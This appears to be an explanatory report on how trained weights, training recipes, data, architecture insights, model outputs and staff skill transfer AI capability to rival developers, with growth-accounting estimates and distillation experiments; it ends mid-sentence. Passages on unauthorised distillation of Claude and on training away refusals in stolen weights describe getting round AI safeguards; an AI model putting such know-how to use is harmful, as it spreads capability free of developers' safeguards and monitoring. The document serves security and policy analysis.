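# Which kinds of AI know-how transfer capability to a rival developer

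## The kinds of know-how and what it means for capability to transfer

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Their advantage comes partly from money and computing power, and partly from know-how that competitors could use if they obtained it. Some of this know-how is stored in files and documents, some exists only in engineers' heads, and some reaches customers through the models' answers.

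Capability can pass from one developer to a rival through six channels: a model's trained weights, its training recipe, the data, insights about architecture, the model's outputs, and the staff's unwritten skill. All six come from the same production process.

### How developers build a leading model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, given by a number called a weight. During training, the network makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it.

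The developer first chooses the architecture (how the layers connect and what each one computes) and gathers and cleans the training text. Most leading models use the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism helps the model give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input. Architecture insights and much of the data enter the process at this stage.

The next stage is pre-training, in which the model reads web pages, code and scientific writing and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A failed run at that scale is extremely expensive, so developers make the main choices beforehand with small experiments. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes this process in unusual detail. It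 covers six models that the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released with almost everything used to build them. The team fitted a rule for how strongly to adjust the weights at each model size, and chose the mix of text by predicting benchmark scores at full scale. Its largest model then read 15.1 trillion tokens, followed by another 1.9 trillion, chosen more carefully, that taught it to handle much longer documents. Choices like these make up the first part of a training recipe.

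Pre-training produces a model that knows a great deal but is not yet very useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, says that pre-training builds the ability to compress the information in text, while reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant.

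This later work, post-training, relies on two main methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it attempts tasks that a program can check, such as a bug fix that must pass a test, and training favours whatever led to success. Developers use the two methods in sequence. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went through a small round of SFT on worked reasoning, then large-scale reinforcement learning, then SFT on the best answers from the model so far, then more reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on these methods, describes the pattern at the frontier as a loop in which each stage produces training material for the next.

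At deployment, the developer adds filters and tools around the model and lets people use it through an app or through an interface for other companies' software. From then on, the model's outputs leave the company in bulk. Skill matters at every stage, because staff have to decide which experiments to run and whether to believe the results.

### The six channels

Weights are the most tangible of the six. Anyone who has them can run and modify the model. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 379 billion weights at two bytes each, or 758 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The smallest takes 2.2 gigabytes and is small enough for a phone. A rival can get the weights if the developer publishes them, which makes the model "open-weight", or if someone copies them without permission. The rival then needs chips to run the model and a few competent engineers, but no research programme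 or training data. Studying the weights closely can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

A training recipe is the ordered procedure for producing a model: the stages, settings, data mixture, reward design and fixes for known failures. It may be spread across many files. The K2 Team's release includes 17 code repositories, logs from 58 training runs and a report of well over a hundred pages. When the team trained its smallest model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, the variety in the model's answers collapsed, and the team fixed this by alternating mathematics with coding. Its other small models fell into repetitive loops after long training on multi-step tasks, so the team added a short corrective stage. Each fix can be written down in a sentence but took experiments to find. A recipe can reach a rival through stolen code, a leaked document or conversation, but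 the rival needs computing power, data and engineers to carry it out.

Data covers the text for pre-training, the example answers for SFT and the training environments for RLVR. The K2 Team's published training data comes to 21.6 terabytes. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI in January 2026, give the example of an environment that is a working imitation of a spreadsheet program. The model receives a task, such as building a table of revenue by region, and acts inside the program, and then an automatic grader compares the result with a reference solution. Developers build some environments themselves and buy others from specialist vendors, who may sell exclusively to one customer or sell the same product to several. A rival can therefore buy data, as well as get it through publication or theft. The rival also needs a training pipeline that can use the data, though a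 developer without large-scale reinforcement learning can still collect successful attempts at an environment's tasks and use them for SFT.

The distinction between data and recipe is unclear in practice. The K2 Team released software that regenerates the data for its later training stages, and a rival with that software has something closer to a recipe than a dataset.

An architecture insight is an idea about the design of the network itself, and it may fit in one sentence. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", a network that contains many sub-networks and activates only a few for each token, which saves computation. One of the K2 Team's new ideas was to use the same technique in part of the attention mechanism. A specialist could act on little more than that description. Such an idea can reach a rival through a paper, a published model's configuration file or a chat at a party.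 But the rival usually has to train a new model from scratch to benefit, because the architecture is set before training starts.

Architecture insights and recipes are both kinds of algorithmic insight. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines these as techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, excluding weights and raw datasets. According to the study, insights are harder to contain than weights because they are scattered across code, messages and memories. Some insights are also visible from outside the developer. Competitors could see that a model reasons at length before it answers, for example, but a subtle training trick leaves no obvious trace.

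Developers act as though a few written lines could help a rival. Before the independent evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The stated aim was to take out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders cannot check how much the missing passages would have helped those developers.

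A rival can gain capability from a model's outputs through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The technique is widespread and usually legitimate. Developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones, as Anthropic noted in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a post that accused three competitors of distilling its model Claude without permission. In the strict form, the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, but an outside rival normally sees only text and trains on that. The most useful text is the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer, which many developers hide partly for this reason. Rivals can get outputs through normal customer access, so a developer cannot prevent distillation completely without closing its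 business. A rival needs that access, a reasonably good student model, many questions, and much less computing power than pre-training takes.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people use but have not written down. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), describe the part people still do better than AI as research taste, meaning a sense of which questions deserve effort, which findings are believable and when to give up on a line of work. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, so the scarce human skill there is probably shifting from writing software towards this kind of judgement. People take tacit knowledge with them when they change jobs, and pass on smaller amounts when they talk to friends elsewhere. A rival must hire the person and supply enough computing power for good judgement about experiments to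 be useful.

### Level, rate and timing

"Capability transfer" can mean an increase in a rival's level, which is how capable its best model is now, or in its rate, which is how fast it can make better models unaided. Stolen weights raise the level at once, but the thief learns little from them alone about building a successor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly say that weights provide immediate, deployable capability, while an insight confers a "generative advantage" that the holder can apply to generation after generation of models.

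Suppose, for illustration, that a leader's models improve by one point a month and a rival's by half a point, and the rival is 12 points behind. If the rival steals the leader's weights, the gap falls to zero that day, then grows by half a point a month, assuming the rival builds on the stolen model at its old pace. If the rival instead acquires the recipes and people it needs to match the leader's pace, the gap stays at 12 points. The stolen weights would leave the rival closer to the leader for the first two years, after which the faster pace would be worth more.

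A single insight falls somewhere in between. Researchers often measure progress in effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency

An insight that doubles efficiency gives a rival more than a single jump in its level of capability, because it doubles the effective compute of every model the rival trains from then on. But it does not help the rival find the next insight. People who can keep finding insights provide the purest gain in the rate of progress. Weights may also be starting to provide more than a gain in level, because a model that writes most of a company's code could do the same for whoever steals it.

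Two further measures of transfer are how soon the gain arrives and how quickly it goes out of date. Stolen weights work as soon as they are running on suitable servers. Gains from outputs arrive after a round of post-training, which took 13.3 days of running time for the largest K2-Horizon model, excluding data preparation. Gains from an architecture insight arrive only after a new pre-training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses three months as an illustrative figure for a new run and adds the time a rival spends discovering which version of an idea works.

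An insight loses its value when something better replaces it or when the rival would have found it anyway, which could take weeks or years depending on the insight. Training tasks lose their value as the model gets better at them. According to Barber and Denain's interviewees, a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves, and a developer might discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. The same set of tasks can therefore be worth a lot to one rival and nothing to another, depending on how often each rival's model already solves them.

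The definitions alone suggest the following expectations.

| Channel | Mainly raises | Gain can arrive | Goes out of date when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Level | Once the model is running | The leader's next model appears |
| Training recipe | Rate | After the next training run | Better methods replace it |
| Data | Level | After the next training stage that uses it | Models master the tasks |
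| Architecture insight | Efficiency of all later models | After a new pre-training run | A better design appears, or rivals find it themselves |
| Outputs (distillation) | Level | After a round of post-training | The teacher's successor appears |
| Tacit knowledge | Rate | Gradually, after hiring | Slowly, as methods change or AI takes over the work |

### Who receives the know-how

A well-funded competitor already has chips, engineers and data, so it may need only a hint. It can test an overheard idea within days and build it into its next model. It has less reason to use another company's weights, because its own models are nearly as good and using the weights would carry a serious legal risk.

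Epoch AI calls developers with about a tenth of the leader's computing power "compute-poor", and counts many Chinese developers and makers of open-weight models among them. They can invent better methods faster than the leader, replicate the leader's methods, or train on the leader's outputs (distillation). Only invention gives them a direct chance of overtaking the leader, though replication and distillation may bring them close enough to try. A new method narrows the gap only if it helps them more than it helps the leader, because an idea that doubles efficiency for both sides leaves a tenfold gap in effective compute unchanged.

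States can both steal AI know-how and use the capability it provides. An intelligence service can combine hacking, recruitment of insiders and pressure on suppliers in ways few companies would dare, and it can pass what it takes to domestic developers. A state may also want a capable model for its own military or surveillance work, so the model's level of capability would matter to it immediately.

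A small malicious group cannot pre-train a leading model and has no reason to care about its rate of improvement, because it wants a single dangerous ability and needs it only once. Open or stolen weights serve that purpose directly. Cheap post-training and prompting methods do too, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single them out because small teams could use them to strengthen models that anyone can download.

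### Three safety concerns

Much know-how does good when it spreads. People disagree about whether it is better to let general improvements spread widely or to control them, and the answer may change as models become more capable. But a transfer could make the world less safe in three ways, and a protection is worth its drawbacks to the extent that it prevents these harms.

Dangerous capability could spread without safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and they also filter inputs and outputs and watch for suspicious accounts. Someone who has the weights can train away the refusals and run the model without the developer's monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risk after a release of weights as irreversible, since no one can recall the copies. Anthropic argues that distilled models are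 also unlikely to keep the safeguards of the model they were trained to copy. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the filters and monitoring stay on the original developer's servers and the rival chooses which behaviour to copy.

The leader could also lose lead time that it might have used for safety work. Kaplan discusses a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers adopt common capability limits and hold at each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to continue. A company can manage this if its nearest rival is a year behind, but holding is much harder if the rival is two months behind. Favaro and Clark warn that a slowdown that merely lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. However, a company may use its lead for something other than safety.

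Finally, more developers could gain the ability to advance the frontier. Favaro and Clark think a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Each additional developer at the frontier is another party to persuade and inspect, and another that might build something it cannot control. A leader can lose lead time without a rival gaining the ability to advance the frontier. Distillation, for example, can bring a rival close behind the leader but cannot by itself put it ahead, because the student model needs an existing teacher model.

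## What growth accounting says each kind is worth

Economists use growth accounting to separate the economic growth explained by extra workers and machines from the remainder, which they credit to better ways of working. AI researchers apply the same method to models. They express improvements in recipes, data and architecture as multiples of computing power, so a stolen idea can be compared with a bigger stock of chips.

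### How researchers estimate efficiency

The formula for effective compute becomes E = C × A, where C is physical compute (counted in arithmetic operations) and A is efficiency. Researchers can estimate C from the number of chips and the length of the training run, but they have to infer A by estimating how much compute an older method would have needed to match a newer model, then dividing by the compute the newer model used. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares A to productivity in economics, which is the residual growth that measured inputs don't explain. A therefore combines the effects of better data, better design and measurement error.

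*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show how a company could calculate its efficiency gain from its own records. Suppose its 2025 model took 10²⁵ operations to train and its 2026 model took 3 × 10²⁵. From the performance of earlier runs, the company works out that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient. But some of that gain may exist only because the 2026 run was larger. If the company used the new methods to train a model with just 10²⁵ operations, the old methods might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it, a gain of 2.5 times. The smaller figure matters more to a rival with few chips, and Davidson wants companies to publish it.

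*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes the main earlier estimate to a 2024 analysis of hundreds of language models by Anson Ho and others. That analysis estimated that the compute required for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of 2.8-fold per year and about 22,000-fold in all. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures: a guess of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about threefold from the prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many models and benchmarks on one scale, so that even models tested on different benchmarks could be compared, and estimated a gain of about sixfold a year.

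How much credit know-how gets depends on the estimated rate of algorithmic progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, better methods would then account for about 39% of the growth in effective compute at the older rate and 53% at the newer one. Kaplan, who has internal records that outside researchers lack, goes further and says algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

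All these rates are rough. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) shows that an earlier estimate for image recognition could vary about tenfold depending on whether the researcher chose an easy or a hard performance target. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that relaxing some common assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. Sixfold a year is a reasonable working figure, but threefold is about as easy to defend.

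### Architecture, data and training method

To find out what A consists of, Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without the main improvements of the period. They removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so the whole set made models 7.9 times as efficient, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even after adding published estimates for the improvements they did not test, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, far short of 22,000.

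Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing gain comes from two changes that become more valuable as training runs grow. The larger was the move to the transformer from the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text strictly in order. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, its advantage would be 352-fold. The other change was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, which gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain the researchers could reconstruct, again on a logarithmic scale.

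The largest transformer tested had only 29 million weights, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. Few people have studied how best to scale up an LSTM, and better settings might narrow the gap with the transformer. The reconstruction also falls short of the older estimate by a factor of 6.5, and better data or many small ideas could explain the difference. Even if the numbers are fairly far off, there would probably still be two very large gains and many small ones.

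As a rough estimate, a typical architecture insight is worth well under a factor of two to a developer that learns of it. Mixture of experts, one of the better insights, is worth about a factor of two according to the literature that Gundlach and colleagues surveyed. Very rarely, an idea like the transformer is worth a factor of hundreds. A rival should therefore expect a modest saving from a random design idea, though the next transformer would be well worth hiding.

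The historical total is also a poor measure of what a rival could gain by theft now. The inventors of both large changes published them, so every serious developer already uses them. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the starting point matters with a series of mixture-of-experts models, each trained on more compute than the last. The series appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM. But it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so a rival that already has the transformer can gain only that factor of two.

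Data may explain more of the gain than design does, at least in small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public model recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each of those years, and trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations. The newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so a rival could take one without the other. Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research hardly mattered, because much of it went into making very large runs possible, which their small runs could not show. Large models can also absorb mediocre text that would waste a small model's capacity. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) defends a similar view but notes that leading developers had recently begun to adopt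 bigger architectural changes, such as a new attention mechanism from DeepSeek.

These accounts are weakest on the third component, training method, because most of them cover only pre-training. Researchers usually measure a pre-trained model by its loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pre-training loss was about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports the same pattern for three versions of Claude Sonnet, which had nearly identical loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. The tests were run in different configurations, so small differences in score may mean little, but the 22-point gap between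 GPT-4o and o3 is hard to explain that way.

An account based on loss alone would assign no value to the methods behind o3. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by about ten, though these models cost much more to run. If that is about right, this one advance in post-training was worth more than a year of ordinary progress. The reinforcement learning parts of a recipe are therefore probably the most valuable for a rival to obtain, and the standard estimates barely cover them.

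### What a rival with little compute can use

If the value of a method grows with the size of the training run, a small developer gets less from the same stolen file. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that with a tiny training budget of 10¹⁶ operations, the algorithmic progress of the whole period might have produced only about a 20-fold gain, while cheaper hardware would have produced about a 32-fold gain over ten years. A company with a tenth of the leader's chips operates at a far larger scale and would keep a much larger share of the gain from algorithms.

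The same dependence makes good ideas hard to find. An idea can look mediocre or even harmful in a small experiment and help only at a scale the experimenter cannot reach. A developer with little compute may already have read about the right method and dropped it after a disappointing test. So a leaked message confirming that a method works at full scale could be worth more to such a rival than the description of the method, which may have been public for years.

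If Patel and Han are right that small models gain most from careful filtering, better pre-training data is one of the few improvements that help developers with little compute more than they help the leader. This would apply more to a leader's private data than to the public datasets Patel and Han tested, which those developers can already download.

An anonymous commenter, backslashN (2026), notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that Kaplan's figure of 10²⁶ operations includes reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, and worries that trailing developers may soon have enough compute to use whatever methods they learn. The worry is reasonable, although the figure covers most of the year's Claude models and the very strongest may have taken more. A leader can do the final training run for an excellent model with fairly little compute because it has already used much more to find out how.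 A rival that steals those methods does not have to repeat all of that search.

### A worked comparison

In an illustrative case, a rival has a tenth of the leader's compute and uses year-old methods in a field where efficiency improves sixfold a year. The leader then has 10 times the compute and 6 times the efficiency, which gives it 60 times the rival's effective compute.

If the rival steals the leader's current recipes, the two are equally efficient and the gap in effective compute falls to a factor of 10. But the rival has no better model until it completes a new training run, which might take three months. In that time, the leader's methods improve by a further factor of about 1.6 (the fourth root of 6). When the rival's model is ready, the leader can begin its next one with about 16 times as much effective compute as the rival used.

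If the rival steals the weights of the leader's best model instead, the gap closes at once for that model. The next model the rival trains from scratch will still be 60 times behind the leader, and worse than the stolen one. If methods improve sixfold a year and the rival gets no new chips, it would need about 2.3 years before its own training runs could match the stolen model. The wait would be about 1.3 years if the rival's compute also grew fourfold a year, the rate Josh You gives for Anthropic's spending on compute in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

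A 60-fold gap in effective compute produces a much smaller gap in prediction error, because error falls slowly as compute grows. In the small models that Gundlach and colleagues trained, the avoidable part of the error was inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.093. If that held for large models, 60 times the effective compute would remove only about a third of the avoidable error. A modest fall in error can still make a large difference to what a model can do.

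The table below shows how the results change with the assumptions. The second and third columns compare what the two developers could start training on the day of the theft. The last column compares the rival's finished model with what the leader could start training by the time that model is finished.

| Assumption changed | Gap without stolen recipes | Gap with stolen recipes | Gap three months later |
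|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 10 | 16 |
| Efficiency improves threefold a year | 30 | 10 | 13 |
| Rival's methods are only six months old | 24 | 10 | 16 |
| Rival has a third of the leader's compute | 18 | 3 | 5 |
| Leader's compute grows fourfold a year, rival's not at all | 60 | 10 | 22 |
| Leader's methods are worth only half as much at the rival's scale | 60 | 20 | 31 |

Stolen recipes close a rival's gap in methods but not its gap in chips. They are therefore most dangerous when taken by a rival with plenty of chips but poor methods, such as a rich company that started late or a state that can commandeer data centres. A rival that is short of chips will still be well behind even if it steals every recipe.

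How long the gain lasts depends on what the rival would have done without the theft. Suppose that after the theft the rival improves its methods threefold a year while the leader improves its own sixfold. The gap then doubles every year and is back at 60 after about 2.6 years. Without the theft, it would have been 360 by then, so the gap is still six times smaller than it would have been. But if the rival would have learned the same methods within a year from papers, hints and its own experiments, the theft has saved it one year.

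Growth accounting cannot show which of these is closer to the truth, because it records when methods improved, not who would have found them anyway. It also assumes that a recipe works as soon as a rival has it, although the rival may lack the people to make it work. Tacit knowledge is not measured separately and is included in A. Finally, a general index of capability is of little use for assessing a group that wants help with a single dangerous task, which might need far less effective compute than matching the leader's general capability.

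### Whether to protect secrets before weights

By 2024 some people worried about Chinese espionage were arguing that AI companies should protect their algorithmic secrets before their weights. They said that stealing the weights of GPT-4, then one of the best models, would have gained China little because better models were on the way. The methods for those models were already under development, so a leak would do damage years before the weights existed. They thought the secrets might be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. Thousands of employees had access to these secrets and could give many of them away in a short conversation. They also wanted work on weight security to begin immediately, since it would take years to build.

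The figure of 10 to 100 depends on the leader being years ahead and on efficiency improving about threefold a year. At that rate, a two-year lead gives a factor of 10 and a four-year lead a factor of 100. At sixfold a year, a factor of 10 takes only about 15 months. But even at the faster rate, a six-month lead gives a factor of 2.4, which is useful to a rival but not decisive. The argument also relied on American companies no longer publishing their best methods and being able to keep them secret if they tried.

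In April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether invention, replication or distillation favours compute-poor developers over the leader. Invention does not seem to favour them. Compute-rich developers can run more experiments and pay junior researchers about twice as much, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and the transformer and reasoning models both came from companies with a lot of compute. Replication helps both sides, because a leader can also read a rival's papers and hire its staff. Epoch AI guesses that distillation gives the compute-poor a several-fold advantage, the largest of the three but probably less than tenfold. It concludes that compute-poor developers probably cannot make up a tenfold disadvantage, though a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that.

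Theft does better on this test than ordinary replication because the leader gains nothing from a rival that has stolen its recipes, unless the rival publishes improvements to them. So I would not read Epoch AI's result as a reason to relax about secrets, although both it and the worked comparison give reason to doubt that secrets alone would put a compute-poor rival ahead.

The cost of discovering a complete recipe may be a better guide to its value. Epoch AI finds that AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on experiments, and the rest on final training runs and serving customers. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, also spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development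 and less than a third on serving customers. The R&D figure includes final training runs, so the filing alone does not show how much went to experiments.

Epoch AI takes the spending of MiniMax and Zhipu AI as a sign that know-how leaking from the leading developers has not spared the two companies the cost of experiments. That inference is reasonable for what has leaked so far, which is mostly hints, papers and the memories of people who changed jobs. A full set of recipes, with logs of the failed runs, would let a rival skip many more experiments, though nobody has published a measurement of how many.

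The spending on experiments also puts a limit on what a rival can gain by hiring. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

In this model, a rival that hired a team as good as the leader's but had only a tenth of the leader's compute for experiments would progress about 35% as fast. To keep up, its researchers would have to be six to seven times as productive as the leader's. The exponents are a modelling choice and could easily be wrong, but they would have to be quite different for talent to fully substitute for compute.

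The growth model also suggests that the order of priorities may have changed since 2024. If a stolen AI model doubled a rival's effective research labour, progress would be about 1.5 times as fast, provided the rival had enough chips to run it without taking any from experiments. METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli thinks the true share is below half, because the company probably expanded its compute for experiments at the same time. Even the lower figure would mean that AI now contributes noticeably to research. Secrets came first in the 2024 argument partly because the weights of the day were of little use to a thief, with an exception for the weights of a model that could automate AI research. That exception is beginning to apply, so the case for leaving weights until later is weaker, while the case for guarding recipes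 is as strong as before.

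## Experiments on training a model from another model's outputs

Growth accounting works backwards from finished models, so it can only infer how much a piece of know-how contributed. The effect of distillation is easier to measure, because researchers can test a student model, train it on a teacher's outputs and test it again. Many have done so since DeepSeek and other companies released strong models that anyone can use as a teacher.

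### Three ways to copy a teacher

When a language model writes, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next and then picks one. For the strict form of distillation, which matches those probabilities, researchers run the same text through both models, compare the two sets of figures at each position, and adjust the student's weights to shrink the difference. They usually measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

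loss = Σ p(token) × log [p(token) ÷ q(token)]

Here p is the teacher's probability, q is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives 70% to "so", 20% to "therefore" and 10% to "but", while the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.085, and it falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Each position therefore provides information about all the plausible words, including those the teacher did not pick.

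A rival without access to the probabilities can use SFT instead. It collects questions, has the teacher answer them, and trains the student to write the same text:

loss = −Σ log q(token the teacher wrote)

This sum covers the positions in the teacher's answer, including the reasoning trace if the teacher shows one. If the teacher wrote "so", training raises the student's probability for that word from 50% but does not show how likely the teacher was to write "therefore". With enough samples, the student would still learn the proportions, because the teacher would write "therefore" about one time in five.

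In both methods the student practises on text that another model or a person wrote. Once it works alone and makes a mistake of its own, it may be in a situation that the training text never covered. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the attempt. The teacher then works out its own probabilities at each position of that attempt, and training moves the student towards them. The usual loss is the KL divergence with the two models swapped:

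loss = Σ q(token) × log [q(token) ÷ p(token)]

The swapped version penalises the student most for favouring tokens to which the teacher gives a very low probability. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an overview of published training methods, attributes the method's appeal to the fact that a teacher can give feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives the student one score for a whole attempt. Developers often use SFT first to give the student the basics. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of image-and-text models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes this sequence for the smaller models.

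Customers of a closed model normally see only its text, so ordinary paid access permits only SFT. The other two methods need the teacher's probabilities, and on-policy distillation needs them for text that the student wrote. A customer could ask the closed model to grade or correct the student's attempts, but a grade carries much less information than a full set of probabilities. Another obstacle is that model families divide text into tokens differently, which makes their probabilities hard to line up (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, 2026).

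Anyone who holds the teacher's weights can use all three methods. Stolen or published weights are therefore a better source for distillation than a customer account, and they also let a rival run the model directly.

### From copying style to copying reasoning

In 2023 many people in the tech industry believed that cheap imitations of ChatGPT had almost caught up with the original. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. The imitations looked excellent at first. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

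On benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, the imitations scored no higher than the models they started from, and adding more imitation data barely helped. On one set of factual questions, the 13-billion-weight model got 20% right before the training and 15% after, while ChatGPT got 31%. The training mainly passed on ChatGPT's style. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, which probably explains why the crowd workers were so impressed.

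Gudibande and colleagues succeeded with a narrower attempt. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers resembling the factual test, and training on these raised the same model's score from 20% to 27%. They concluded that imitating everything ChatGPT could do would require an enormous and varied dataset, and that developers of open models would gain more by improving their base models (the models produced by pre-training).

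*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, presented results much more favorable to imitators. The company generated 800,000 samples with R1 and trained six smaller open-weight models on them, using SFT alone. The table gives percentage scores for the four models built on Alibaba's Qwen models and, for comparison, GPT-4o, which answers without a long reasoning trace. AIME 2024 is a hard mathematics competition for school students, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

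| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The largest student in the table came within about 10 points of its teacher on all three tests. The smallest easily beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics (AIME) but did much worse at science and programming, so the AIME results alone would overstate how much capability had transferred.

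DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could learn the same skills without a teacher. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science. That model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the student trained from the same base on R1's outputs scored 72.6%. The student also scored 7 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 17 points higher on LiveCodeBench.

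This comparison leaves out the cost of producing R1. It also gives little evidence about reinforcement learning on large models, where the method worked far better. Without any examples from a teacher, it raised DeepSeek's much larger base model from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024. Small models seem to be bad at discovering long reasoning through reinforcement learning but good at copying it from a stronger model. DeepSeek thinks that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, which fits the view that distillation mainly helps a rival catch up.

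Imitation failed in 2023 and worked in 2025, probably in part because the later efforts used more training data. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, more than 25 times the most that Gudibande and colleagues used. Base models had also improved a lot by 2025.

The results also depend on the kind of ability being transferred. To answer a factual question, a model needs to have learned the fact in pre-training, and training on ChatGPT's conversations about other subjects can't supply a missing one. A reasoning trace shows how to break up a problem, check a step and abandon a bad approach, and a student model can apply those methods to any problem for which it already has the knowledge. DeepSeek's student models were also trained largely on worked reasoning and then tested on reasoning, much as the one successful imitation model of 2023 was trained on questions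 like those in its test.

The two studies differ in all these ways at once, so they can't show which difference mattered most. But they are consistent in that the student gained where the teacher's outputs covered the skill and the base model could support it. A rival can collect suitable outputs for a narrow ability fairly easily, but matching a leader at everything is a much bigger job.

### Which teacher and which questions

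A rival still has to decide which model to copy and what to ask it. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on these decisions. For each one, they changed one step in how they made training examples, generated 31,600 examples, and trained the same 7-billion-weight Qwen model on them.

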